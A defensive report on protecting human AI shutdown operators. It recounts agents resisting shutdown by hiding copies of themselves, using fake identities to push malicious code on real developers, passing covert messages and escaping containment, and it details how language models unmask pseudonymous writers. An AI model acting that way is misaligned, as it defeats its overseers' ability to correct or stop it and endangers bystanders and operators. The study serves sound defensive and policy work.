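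Shambaugh thinks it makes little difference to the people targeted whether a person directed the attack or the agent acted on its own, because personalised harassment is now cheap and hard to trace either way. That seems right for the targets, but the distinction matters more to a team deciding what to protect against, because the team can limit what its own system reads and sends but can't do this with a stranger's agent. If a person directed MJ Rathbun's attack, that person belongs with the lone attackers at the bottom of RAND's scale, who can now do more research for the same money.

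Lynch and colleagues later built a simulation based on this case and added a shutdown. Gemini had instructions to comply gracefully if the person running it asked it to stop. When asked, it copied its memory files to a public blog and asked readers to make more copies. When told to take the files down, it removed its public request for copies but kept a secret copy. Gemini resisted the shutdown without researching or threatening the person who ordered it.

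### The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 test

The most detailed account of a real case is UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), which describes a test of hacking ability in which agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. The UK AI Security Institute ran the test 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also records. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

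Most of the 19 came from one Mythos 5 agent, which searched the internet for anything connected with the exercise and wrongly concluded that a real open-source project was part of it. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the agent researched two developers who had no connection with the test. It also used a public record of past work to estimate when its target would be online, and timed its approach accordingly. Ruth's team had worried that her code contributions would reveal her shifts in the same way.

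The agent then submitted malicious code to the project and spent 34 hours trying to get it accepted. When a bystander publicly warned that the code was dangerous, the agent denied it, altered its earlier work to make it look harmless, and used a second invented identity to vouch for the first. It also sent messages and files directly to the developers under false names.

The bystander and the project's maintainer stopped the attack. The bystander, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, told Reuters he hadn't realised he was arguing with an AI. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), he began to doubt his own conclusion after both accounts contradicted him. He tested the code in an isolated environment and confirmed that it was malicious, and the maintainer refused it. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm,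 but judged that in several cases harm had been only narrowly avoided and that this had depended on human vigilance.

The student's doubt matters for stop authority because two invented personas were enough to make him question himself when he was right. A responder working under OpenAI's 30-minute rule would have less time to check, and reassuring messages from apparent colleagues might be more persuasive than messages from strangers.

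The conditions were unusually permissive. To measure the most the models could do, the institute had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. It hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the permitted scope, though agents misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. The institute had no monitoring built for the exercise in place while it ran. The activity began on July 25. The institute's security team noticed unusual network traffic on July 28 and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

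The public can't get the models in this form, so the test provides little evidence about ordinary chatbots. It is more relevant to Ruth, whose alarms concern models still in training or testing. Developers may remove the usual filters at those stages too, and UK AISI points to internal research and other privileged settings as places where capable agents could overstep their authority.

### The October replays

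The agent had repeatedly described the people it was targeting as simulated. If it had sincerely believed this, better information should have stopped it. In October 2026 the institute and Anthropic published separate experiments that tested this by replaying parts of the incident.

During a long task, software periodically condenses a model's progress into notes, and the model continues from those. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the notes from the moment before the agent submitted its malicious code. They added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, then let the model continue in a simulation without internet access. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) gives the results of Anthropic's own replays.

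| Replay of Mythos 5 | What the researchers added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the attack | Nothing | Began the attack in 83% of replays |
| Anthropic, before the attack | A warning that its actions could harm real people | Began the attack in 13% |
| Anthropic, attack under way | Nothing | Stopped by itself in 2% |
| Anthropic, attack under way | Explicit evidence that the developers were real | Stopped in 5% |
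| Institute, about to submit the code | 16 edits indicating a real, unrelated maintainer | Attacked in every sample |
| Institute, about to submit the code | The same edits and an instruction not to attack | Attacked in 3 of 25 samples |

Facts about the target made almost no difference once the model had settled on its plan. Anthropic calls this effect "momentum". The model concluded from its own progress notes that its approach was already valid. A warning before the attack and a direct prohibition both helped a great deal, but neither worked every time.

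Mythos 5 could recognise the harm when asked about it. After about four edits on average, it said more often than not that the attack would hurt a real person and was out of scope, but it still attacked when it resumed the task. Järviniemi and colleagues call this pattern motivated reasoning, and some of the model's justifications were poor. It often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. A team therefore can't rely on a system's own answers to establish that it will leave its operators alone.

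Other models behaved similarly, though less often. Six of the seven that the institute compared frequently attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that an attack would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, possibly in part because it more often suspected an alignment test. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's replays from the point where Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of runs, three other models did so in 0 to 13 percent.

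### How far to treat the system as an adversary

In the blackmail study, the matplotlib case and the institute's test, an agent pressured a named person who was blocking its goal. Kyle could have shut the agent down, and his name was in its inbox. Shambaugh and the open-source maintainer could only refuse an agent's code, and both worked in public. None of the three cases shows an agent trying to uncover the hidden identity of someone who could shut it down.

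This gap is only mildly reassuring. Researchers have measured real skill at deanonymisation in current models, so a lack of ability probably doesn't explain the gap. Agents may have had few occasions to try, because few have had both open internet access and a reason to expect that a particular unknown person would stop them.

The institute's test suggests that an operator could be in danger even if AI systems don't want to survive, though much of the argument over this risk is about whether they do. Both UK AISI and Anthropic concluded that the agent was trying to complete its assigned task, and that was enough for it to research and deceive people. If Ruth pauses a run to investigate an alarm, she blocks the system's task much as the maintainer did.

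An operator with a fast cut-off, such as OpenAI's Control Room, has an advantage over Kyle, the fictional executive, because the system has little time for research or threats once someone gives the instruction to stop it. The risk is greater before the decision, while people are still investigating, or after someone has scheduled a shutdown for later. Kyle's mistake was to let the model learn about his plan hours in advance.

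Stopping one agent may not remove everything it has learned. In the institute's test, an agent set up accounts and left public instructions, and later agents found and used both. These were intended to help with the exercise, but an agent could pass on notes about a person in the same way.

An agent may also pick the wrong person. The two developers in the institute's test became targets because of coincidences in names and records. If an agent can't find out who is on call, it might target whoever looks most like a responder, perhaps one of Ruth's co-authors who has never been on call. Hiding the roster doesn't protect that colleague, so anyone whose public work resembles an operator's should know how to report unusual contact.

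The team should treat the system as an insider whose access it controls. The system is less worrying than a hostile state in one respect, because the team can find out in advance most of what the system can see. The team should keep the duty roster away from AI tools, but names also appear in alert messages, shared calendars and the record of who approved the last pause. Ruth's team should therefore search everything the system can read for her name, and then for any mention of a planned stop.

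## Deciding what to hide, and who must still know

Ruth's employer can't keep everything about her secret and doesn't need to. An adversary who wants to reach her has to learn some of four facts: that she works for the company, that she is an operator, when she is on duty, and where she lives and works. The company can hide each fact separately, and some are much harder to hide than others.

### The four facts compared

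Nobody seems to have measured these drawbacks, so the comparison below rests on judgement. It assumes that Ruth, like many AI researchers, has already published under her own name.

| Fact | Main cost of hiding it | Feasible for Ruth? | How long a leak matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| She works for the company | Publishing without her name or employer | Rarely | As long as she works there |
| She is an operator | No public credit for part of her job | Yes, if many colleagues do similar work | Until she gives up the role, or longer |
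| When she is on duty | Irregular shifts and a restricted roster | Yes, with constant effort | Until the shifts change |
| Where she lives and works | Removing records and changing habits | Home partly, office rarely | Until she moves |

Ruth's employment is the hardest fact to hide because her papers name her employer, and libraries, co-authors and conference organisers keep copies. If she dropped the company's name from new papers, people who follow her work might wonder why, and the change would become an indicator. She would also find it harder to get credit for her research or move to another job. A technician or operations specialist who has never published could hide their employment much more easily. A company might prefer such people for its most sensitive shifts, but they may know less about how models misbehave.

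Her role is easier to hide. The company can leave shutdown duties out of her job title and biography, but this works only if many people who aren't operators look like her from outside. Suppose 60 researchers work on monitoring, 12 of them are operators, and three of the 12 are on duty on any given night. An adversary who picks one of the 60 at random has a 20 percent chance of finding an operator and a 5 percent chance of finding one who is on duty. If the names of the 12 leak, the chance of finding one on duty rises to 25 percent. If the company had drawn its 12 operators from a team of 15, a random guess would find an operator 80 percent of the time, even if nobody revealed who they were.

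The company should therefore choose operators from a large group and apply the same rules to the whole group. If it removes only the operators' pages from its website, the gaps will identify them. Pay can cause the same problem inside the company, because everyone in payroll can identify the operators by their monthly on-call supplement. Paying the supplement to the whole group would cost more but remove the clue.

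Ruth's shifts matter most to an adversary who wants to prevent a stop. They are also the easiest fact to change after a leak. Someone who steals October's roster learns little about November if the company draws up new shifts each month. But the roster has to be accurate and within reach every night, so the company can't simply lock it away.

An operator's home address is useful to almost every adversary. If it leaks, she can't fix the problem in an afternoon, as she could by changing her shifts. Moving house takes months and may uproot a family. The company should therefore start protecting her address before she becomes an operator. It should offer the same help to well-known colleagues who have no stop authority, since attackers have so far gone after prominent people. The office address is usually public, so the company can do little more than keep quiet about which floor or building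 the responders use.

### Who needs which fact

Beyond knowing that Ruth works there, few of her colleagues need more than two of these facts. Payroll needs her address but not her role. The paging system needs her shifts and a phone number but not her address. The colleague who takes over from her needs to know that she is on duty until eight o'clock. Security staff who might have to send help to her home need the address and a note that it has priority, but not the reason.

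This suggests keeping the roster and the home addresses in separate compartments that nobody routinely opens together. A bribed payroll clerk could then sell a long list of addresses but wouldn't know which belonged to people on the roster, and someone who stole the roster would still have to find out where those people live.

In their RAND report on research know-how, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that dividing information into compartments limits how much a single breach reveals and reduces the number of people who know everything. They leave each organisation to decide how many compartments it needs, but suggest drawing the boundaries where people need different access, or where information exists in different forms, such as documents and memory.

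The names on the roster are easy to remember and pass on, so the company has to limit how many people ever read the file, as well as protect it.

### How compartments tighten

RAND sets out five "insight security levels", one for each of its attacker capacities. The levels are cumulative, and compartments begin at level 2.

| Level | How compartments work | Cost in daily work |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Managers share sensitive work only with people who need it. There are no formal compartments | Small: people have to ask before they get access |
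| 3 | Each compartment has a codeword, a list of authorised people and its own confidentiality agreement. Software enforces the list and monitors transfers | Noticeable: no personal devices for sensitive work, labelled documents, random checks, slower exchanges between teams |
| 4 | Each compartment has its own encryption keys. The most sensitive material needs more than one person's approval, and the operating system tracks copies | Heavy: no phones in secure areas, remote work only from approved sites, reviews of travel and publications, reports on relationships |
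| 5 | The top compartments have separate buildings and staff. Data moves between them on physical media under a two-person rule | Severe: no remote work, tight limits on travel, possibly living on site |

RAND illustrates the levels by following a single request. Dr Chen, a fictional researcher, needs to know how another team's training recipe depends on the data. At level 2 her manager asks that team's leader, who sends a summary instead of the recipe. At level 3 someone inside the compartment prepares a cleaned-up summary and sends it through a logged channel, and the monitoring system flags it as the first transfer between the two teams. Level 4 adds approval from two people and a hidden marker that would identify Dr Chen's copy if it leaked. At level 5 she doesn't know who belongs to the other team, so an administrative office has to pass on her request.

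The same method works for questions about the roster. Suppose an engineer planning risky maintenance wants to know whether an experienced responder will be on duty on Friday night. The person who keeps the roster can answer yes or no without giving a name. A log of such questions would also help the company notice someone who asked about every night in the month.

These levels rest on expert opinion. RAND didn't measure how often each one stops an attack, and it says the levels should not be used as a compliance checklist. The experts strongly agreed that compartments were necessary but disagreed about the most disruptive measures, mainly over whether the extra security was worth the burden on a particular organisation.

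### What works for people as well as knowledge

Most of the level 3 measures are suitable for protecting a list of operators. A codeword unrelated to the team's purpose lets staff book rooms and file requests without revealing what the team does. A record of who is authorised to see the names shows who could have leaked one. When someone leaves the team, the company can end their access the same day, change the shifts and remind them what they agreed to keep private.

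RAND also recommends compulsory holidays and rotating duties at level 4, because a temporary replacement may notice misconduct that the usual person has hidden. Reviewing papers and social media profiles before publication would also help if the review covers everyone in the larger group, not just the operators.

A company can put a different invisible marker in each copy of the roster so that it can trace a leak. RAND also suggests "canary traps", which are slightly false versions of a secret that identify the leaker when they surface. A false roster would be dangerous, because somebody might rely on it in an emergency and page a person who is asleep and has no authority. The marker should leave the names and times correct.

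The strictest levels also conflict with an operator's job. At level 5, RAND puts security ahead of availability and allows no exceptions to its strict constraints, even when systems are down. This makes sense for a training recipe, since the company can usually wait another day to read it, but a shutdown team may have only minutes. Someone must be able to find the responder's phone number even if the normal system has failed, so the roster needs a fast emergency procedure that leaves a record.

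Phones and remote work raise the same difficulty. If responders can't have phones in a secure area, the company needs another way to alert them there. If it bans all remote work, nobody can answer an alarm from home at 3 a.m., so it has to keep staff in the building overnight. Operators housed on site would respond faster, but an observer could watch them all come and go at one address.

Requiring employees to report their relationships and monitoring their movements could expose an outsider's attempt to recruit them. These measures would also add to the personal files an attacker could steal, and might drive away good job candidates. Ruth's team could ask operators to report suspicious approaches without recording everyone they date.

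For most companies, level 3 seems sensible for the roster and the list of operators, since it matches the OC3 attackers they should plan for first. They can add separate encryption keys and two-person approval from level 4 for any document that connects names to decisions. The full restrictions of level 5 would make sense only for a system that a leading state might go to almost any lengths to attack.

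### The case against secrecy

Critics could reasonably object that hiding operators shields them from deserved scrutiny, not only from attackers. If an unnamed responder dismisses a real alarm, the public can't judge whether that person was careless. An unnamed responder could also abuse the role, for instance by halting a rival team's experiment or letting a friend's run continue.

The company might benefit from secrecy. It could claim to have a well-trained team with the authority to stop any run, even if the posts were vacant or executives routinely overruled the people in them, and outsiders couldn't easily check. This may be the most serious objection to secrecy, because it concerns whether anyone can stop the system at all.

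Secrecy can also keep warnings from reaching operators. A researcher who notices an agent doing something strange may not know whom to tell, and responders in a strict compartment may not hear what other teams have seen. Events at OpenAI in the weeks before its models broke into Hugging Face show how damaging such gaps can be, though secrecy doesn't seem to have caused them.

### OpenAI's alerts from May to July 2026

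The agents were running in an environment that was meant to keep them off the internet. They could install software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted internally, and they learned to misuse it. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, allows a fairly detailed reconstruction:

- **Late May.** Agents had been leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, which became an improvised message board, and had found a way through it to the internet. Around May 26 an internal team saw an agent using the board, along with some forbidden internet access.
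- **June 26.** Agents gained administrator access to Artifactory.
- **June 27.** A monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation called ExploitGym and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route through the network. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.
- **July 4 and 5.** Heavy traffic from the agents knocked Artifactory offline. After a new alert, responders found signs that someone or something had taken administrator control. They took the service down and revoked the agents' credentials.
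- **July 7 and 8.** OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on a rebuilt service. By the end of July 8 agents had reached the internet again and created another message board.
- **July 11 to 13.** Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.
- **July 19 and 20.** Another alert led OpenAI to stop the evaluation, and its investigators connected the agents to the Hugging Face breach.

People at OpenAI had therefore seen the message board at least twice before the outage. Yet OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders handling the July 5 incident were not aware of the board or of the significance of the agents' communication. They dealt with the stolen administrator access and the exposed credentials. If they had also known that the agents were sharing methods of escape, they would have had a strong reason to keep the evaluations stopped,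 though it is impossible to say whether they would have done so.

The advice of June 27 was a different kind of mistake, at least partly one of judgement, because the responders had found the message board and still thought the run could continue. They may not have known about the May sightings, or they may have known and thought the behaviour harmless. OpenAI doesn't explain their reasoning, which makes it hard for other companies to learn from the decision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, criticises the report for leaving out what OpenAI's employees were thinking.

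OpenAI attributes the weakness in its response to behaviour that didn't fit the usual categories of safety or security incident and that required expertise from several teams. It doesn't blame secrecy for any of these failures. It plans to define which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must join the response, and who may decide to pause a run or approve its return. None of this suggests that employees couldn't find out who the responders were, so the incident isn't evidence that hiding operators causes missed warnings. It does show that a company can lose track of a warning even without that secrecy, so a company that hides its operators has to take extra care.

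OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. A page only helps if the person who receives it acts. The alert of June 27 reached responders two weeks before the breach, but the run continued. The 30-minute pause rule now makes it less likely that a run will continue after an alert.

Knowing where to send a warning is of limited use if the recipient can set it aside without recording a reason. In September 2026, The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before the breach, worried that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. According to the employees, executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could come out on time, and the company added no security measures.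 An OpenAI spokesman said the company took such concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them.

### Keeping warnings and decisions visible

The simplest safeguard is a single contact point that always reaches whoever is on duty. A researcher who sees something odd can call or message it without knowing Ruth's name, and Ruth can reply under a role name such as "Responder 7". The researcher should get an acknowledgement within a set time and have another contact to try if none arrives.

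The compartment should restrict who knows about the operators, but it shouldn't keep information from them. When Ruth opens an alarm, she should see earlier reports about the same system, including minor ones from teams she has never met. At OpenAI, a record of such reports could have shown the May sightings to the staff on call on June 27.

A log should record each decision under the responder's role name, along with the time of the alarm, the evidence available and the reason for the decision. It should also record who received the information and whether anyone more senior overruled the responder. An entry for June 27 would have shown the leaders handling the July 5 outage that colleagues had already found a message board, and why those colleagues thought it safe to continue.

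RAND recommends storing critical security records on media that nobody can overwrite. The decision log is a good candidate, but it is also an attractive target for thieves. If Responder 7 appears in the log every fourth week for a year, a thief can compare those weeks with the ones when Ruth published no code and infer that she is Responder 7. The company should therefore change the role names regularly and store the list of who holds each role separately from the log.

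### A sealed register of names

That key can be a sealed register, a restricted record of who held each role name and when. It should also record who appointed each operator and what training they had. It doesn't need home addresses or future shifts, which would make it far more useful to an attacker.

Somebody outside the operators' own management, such as the company's chief lawyer or the secretary of a board committee, should keep the record of operators' names. Two people should have to agree before anyone opens it, and they should agree only for purposes the company has set in advance, such as investigating suspected abuse or answering a lawful demand from a regulator. The custodians should log every opening and normally tell the operators whose names they looked up, but they can delay the notice if it would damage an investigation.

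The register should be out of reach of the AI systems that the operators oversee. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that on July 19, OpenAI's agents were able to read 956 secrets stored in the company's own systems, including credentials for its monitoring tool. A register stored with those secrets would have been exposed too, as would one whose encryption key was among them. Since people rarely open the register, keeping it on paper in a safe may be better.

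A custodian could still alter the register after a bad decision. To guard against this, the company can give an outside auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the register each month, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone edits an entry. The auditor can later check the register against the code without having held a copy of the names. The file should include a long random number so that someone with a list of likely operators can't test guesses against the code.

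The register lets the company discipline a careless or corrupt operator, but the public still won't know who that person was. The company can reduce this loss of public accountability by naming an executive, whose role is usually public anyway, to answer for every decision to stop a run or let it continue. It can also require a quorum for the most serious decisions, to limit what one hidden person could do alone.

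### What auditors should see

Outside auditors can check that the hidden team exists. They could choose several past nights at random and ask the company to prove that someone with stop authority was on duty and reachable. They could also compare the decision log with the original alarms to see whether anyone left out an embarrassing entry. For most of this work, they need only role names. If they need to interview a responder, they can do so on the company's premises and leave with no record of names.

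AI companies have already given outsiders comparable access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared non-public information with METR, which evaluates AI models, for a risk report in May 2026. After the Hugging Face breach, two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI.

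*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) states that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. An auditor who had checked a shutdown team could make a similar statement about the names withheld. Readers would still have to trust the auditor, but they wouldn't have to rely on the company's word alone.

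The investigation also shows how a narrow remit can leave out the people involved. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only July 7 to 13, but the investigators list a longer period, starting on June 26. Both periods exclude the May sightings, and the investigators studied the agents' behaviour, not the decisions of OpenAI's staff. An audit of stop authority should cover those decisions from the earliest warning onward.

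### What the law requires

California's SB 53 is the only one of three relevant laws whose main duties already apply to a company like Ruth's. It came into force on January 1, 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*). Companies that train the largest models and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must publish a safety framework explaining how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, an archived copy of the law). They can describe those arrangements by role, because the law doesn't require them to name the people responsible.

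A company can also remove details from its published documents to protect public safety or its own cybersecurity. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. So it could lawfully withhold the location of a shutdown team, for example. The law forbids a large developer from making materially false statements about how it follows its framework, so claiming to have a team that doesn't exist would be risky.

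Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report has to include only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model, so developers can leave out operators' names.

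The definition of an incident is narrow, and most categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Many near misses would never be reported to the state, so the company's own decision log may be the only record of them.

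The reports that do arrive are exempt from public records requests, although officials may share them with the legislature and the governor (CalMatters, 2025). From 2027, the state will publish annual summaries without identifying details. This confidentiality suits operators but leaves outsiders few ways to check how a particular company responded.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. That leaves little time to reconstruct who knew what, so a company that keeps a good decision log will find it easier to comply. Such deadlines don't help much while a company is unaware of an incident. Forlini notes that OpenAI did not learn that its agents had breached Hugging Face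 until about a week afterwards.

The EU AI Act comes closest to regulating operators directly. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by interrupting them with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires those people's names to be public.

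The two articles will often not cover Ruth's work. "High-risk" refers to particular uses, such as screening job applicants, and to AI in certain regulated products. The Act also generally excludes research and testing before a system reaches the market. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for the uses the Act lists and to August 2, 2028 for regulated products.

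### Protected whistleblowing

SB 53 also protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, which would include an on-call responder like Ruth. Developers may not punish them for warning the authorities about a catastrophic danger, or use a contract to stop them. The confidentiality agreement for Ruth's compartment should say this plainly, since an anxious employee might otherwise assume it forbids all disclosure.

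Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. Greenberg Traurig's *California expands whistleblower retaliation protections for employees in the AI sector* (2025) adds that the employer must give whoever raised the concern monthly updates on its investigation and send its officers and directors quarterly summaries. Such a rule would not have guaranteed that OpenAI's executives acted on the two employees' emails, but it can make a concern harder to forget.

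Contractors don't have the same protection. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, lawmakers removed them from the whistleblower provisions before the bill passed and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A data-centre technician who works for an outside supplier could therefore have the power to disconnect a machine but no protection under these provisions if they report being told not to. A company can fix this itself by promising contractors the same treatment in their contracts.

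Compartments can also make an anonymous report easy to trace. If only four people can read the roster and one of them reports that a manager has falsified it, the manager has four suspects. Reports should therefore go to someone outside the operators' management, who can request a routine audit of several teams at once so that the manager can't tell whether a complaint prompted it. The quarterly summary should also leave out details that only those four people could have known.

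## How writing and timing reveal an operator

Ruth's company can keep her name in a sealed register, but that won't help if an outsider reads her signed papers and her pseudonymous complaints about night alarms and realises that one person wrote them. An outsider might also notice that she goes quiet online whenever the company shuts down a system.

Most people who post under pseudonyms have been safe because linking two accounts by hand can take a skilled investigator hours, and nobody would go to the trouble. Language models can now do much of that work for a few dollars.

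### How language models link accounts

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, break the work into four stages:

1. Extract: a model reads someone's posts and lists the details that might identify them, such as a profession, a city or an unusual hobby.
2. Search: software compares that list with the profiles of thousands of other people and returns the closest ones.
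3. Reason: a model examines the closest profiles and picks the most likely match, or none.
4. Calibrate: the system estimates how sure it is of each match, so that an attacker can act only on the best ones.

Calibration lets an attacker trade recall (the share of true matches found) against precision (the share of guesses that are right).

The paper, which appeared in February, starts with a simpler test in which an AI agent with web search tried to identify people by itself. The researchers needed accounts whose owners they already knew, so they chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They summarised each person's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and asked the agent to identify the person. It was right in 226 cases (67 percent), wrong in 25, and declined to answer in nearly all the others, so 90 percent of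 the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, so a hobbyist with $1,000 could try at least 250 accounts.

The agent also identified 9 of 33 scientists from interviews about how they use AI, which Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. This figure is less certain because the researchers judged the matches by hand and no participant confirmed them. Two of the agent's other answers seemed to be wrong. Still, the interviews probably resemble Ruth's forum posts more closely than the Hacker News profiles do. The scientists expected some privacy, but they described their work in enough detail for the agent to identify some of them.

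Lermen and colleagues warn that the edited Hacker News profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts, since people who link to their LinkedIn page may never have cared about anonymity. The agent did less well in two small tests on Reddit, where it identified 13 of 25 academics but only 9 of 36 people who had asked for career advice. Many in the second group wrote about software in general terms and didn't mention their employers or projects. The 67 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to how often the agent would identify a careful operator.

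An adversary hunting for operators might instead start with a company's known researchers and look for their pseudonymous accounts. Lermen and colleagues used the four-stage method to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to their owners' accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. At 99 percent precision, it matched 45 percent of the profiles. An older technique that compares lists of attributes, such as employers and programming languages, matched 0.1 percent. A larger pool of accounts made people only modestly harder to find. At 90 percent precision, the share of profiles matched fell from 68 percent with 1,000 candidate accounts to 55 percent with 89,000.

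### Recognising a writing style

The four-stage method relies mainly on what people write about. Their style can also identify them, through habits such as punctuation, sentence length and small words like "though" or "however". Ruth's style could identify her even if she left every fact about herself out of a post.

In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper gave Claude Opus 4.7 the first 125 words of an unpublished column, and it named her as the most likely author. She describes the test in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. The model also recognised her from a school progress report and from a college application essay she wrote 15 years earlier. Its explanations were often nonsense, so they would do little to help an attacker judge whether to trust its answer.

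Piper had kept the test secret until a model passed it, according to a post quoted in SFist's *Writer discovers Claude Opus can identify her from 125 words* (2026). One reader's explanation, that the model guessed Piper because it had learned that she plays this game with AI models, therefore seems unlikely. A day after that post, Stevens, a much less famous blogger, repeated the experiment. He reports in *Claude knows who you are* (2026) that the model reliably identified him too.

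These are anecdotes about people with plenty of public writing. When Piper tried the test on friends who publish little under their own names, the model failed. Ruth is in between because her papers are public but her co-authors wrote parts of them.

In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) tested how well writing style reveals who wrote a news article. Their system counts features of a text, such as word length and punctuation, and gives the results to a language model to compare. It was good at checking whether a named suspect wrote an article. With 500 earlier articles by that person, it scored 0.827 on a scale that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect and guessing gets about 0.5. With only ten, it scored 0.674. It did much worse without a suspect, putting the right name first in only 7.8 percent of cases, even with a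 database of journalists' work to search.

An adversary who already suspects Ruth could therefore use her writing style to check whether the forum account is hers. Someone with no suspect would do better to start with the facts in the posts. Zhang and Zhang used GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, so the gap may have narrowed since.

Peer reviews are a closer comparison to an operator's anonymous writing, because they are short technical texts that experts write without signing. Many conferences require researchers who submit papers to review other people's. Wang and Luo (2026), in *ECHO*, took 298 reviews from a platform where reviewers sign their names, removed the names, and tried to find each reviewer's own paper among a median of 414 candidates. Their method ranked the right paper first for 34.6 percent of the reviews with a cheap model, GPT-6 Luna, and for 56.4 percent with the stronger GPT-6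 Astra. Random guessing would succeed 0.5 percent of the time.

Wang and Luo also tested technical content and style separately. With the cheap model, the method ranked the right paper in its top ten for 59 percent of reviews when it used only technical content and 48 percent when it used only style. A reviewer who disguised one could still be identified from the other.

Ruth's company could create the same problem by publishing an incident analysis under the name "Responder 7". An adversary could compare the analysis with papers by the company's 60 monitoring researchers, a much smaller group than Wang and Luo's 414 candidates.

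Peer review also gives some idea of what happens when such names come out. In late 2025 a software fault exposed the identities of authors and reviewers for more than 10,000 papers submitted to ICLR, a major AI conference. Reports of harassment, intimidation and attempted bribery of reviewers followed. People apparently targeted reviewers for their power to block a paper, which is far smaller than the power to stop an AI system.

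Authors are also easier to identify when an attacker has more of their writing. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer, 2026) cites an earlier Reddit experiment in which the true author was among the top eight candidates 2 percent of the time when the attacker had one comment, and 93 percent of the time with 16. An operator might safely post one complaint about a night alarm, but posting them for a year is probably unsafe.

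### When most accounts have no match

Every Hacker News user in the test by Lermen and colleagues had a LinkedIn profile for the agent to find. In a real search, most accounts would belong to people the attacker isn't looking for, and each one is another chance to name the wrong person.

Suppose an adversary collects 1,000 pseudonymous accounts that discuss AI monitoring and tries to match them to employees of Ruth's company. Only 100 of the accounts belong to employees. The adversary finds 67 percent of the true matches, as the agent did, and wrongly names someone for 7.4 percent of all 1,000 accounts.

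The 7.4 percent error rate comes from the agent's 25 mistakes in 338 attempts, all on accounts with a true match. Applying the same rate to the 900 accounts without one is an assumption. The real rate could be lower if the agent declines to answer when nobody fits, or higher if it finds a plausible lookalike.

The adversary ends up with 67 correct names and 74 wrong ones. Just under half of the names, 47.5 percent, are right. Lermen and colleagues give a general formula:

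precision = πR / (πR + πF + (1 − π)W)

π is the share of accounts with a true match, and R is recall. F is the share of matched accounts for which the attacker names the wrong person, and W is the share of unmatched accounts for which the attacker names anyone. In the example, π is 0.1, R is 0.67, and F and W are both 0.074.

| Accounts with a true match, out of 1,000 | Correct names | Wrong names | Share of names that are right |
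|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 670 | 74 | 90% |
| 500 | 335 | 74 | 82% |
| 100 | 67 | 74 | 48% |
| 10 | 7 | 74 | 8% |

The result depends heavily on the assumed value of W. With 100 true matches, the share of correct names would rise to about 80 percent if W were 1 percent, and fall to about 26 percent if W were 20 percent.

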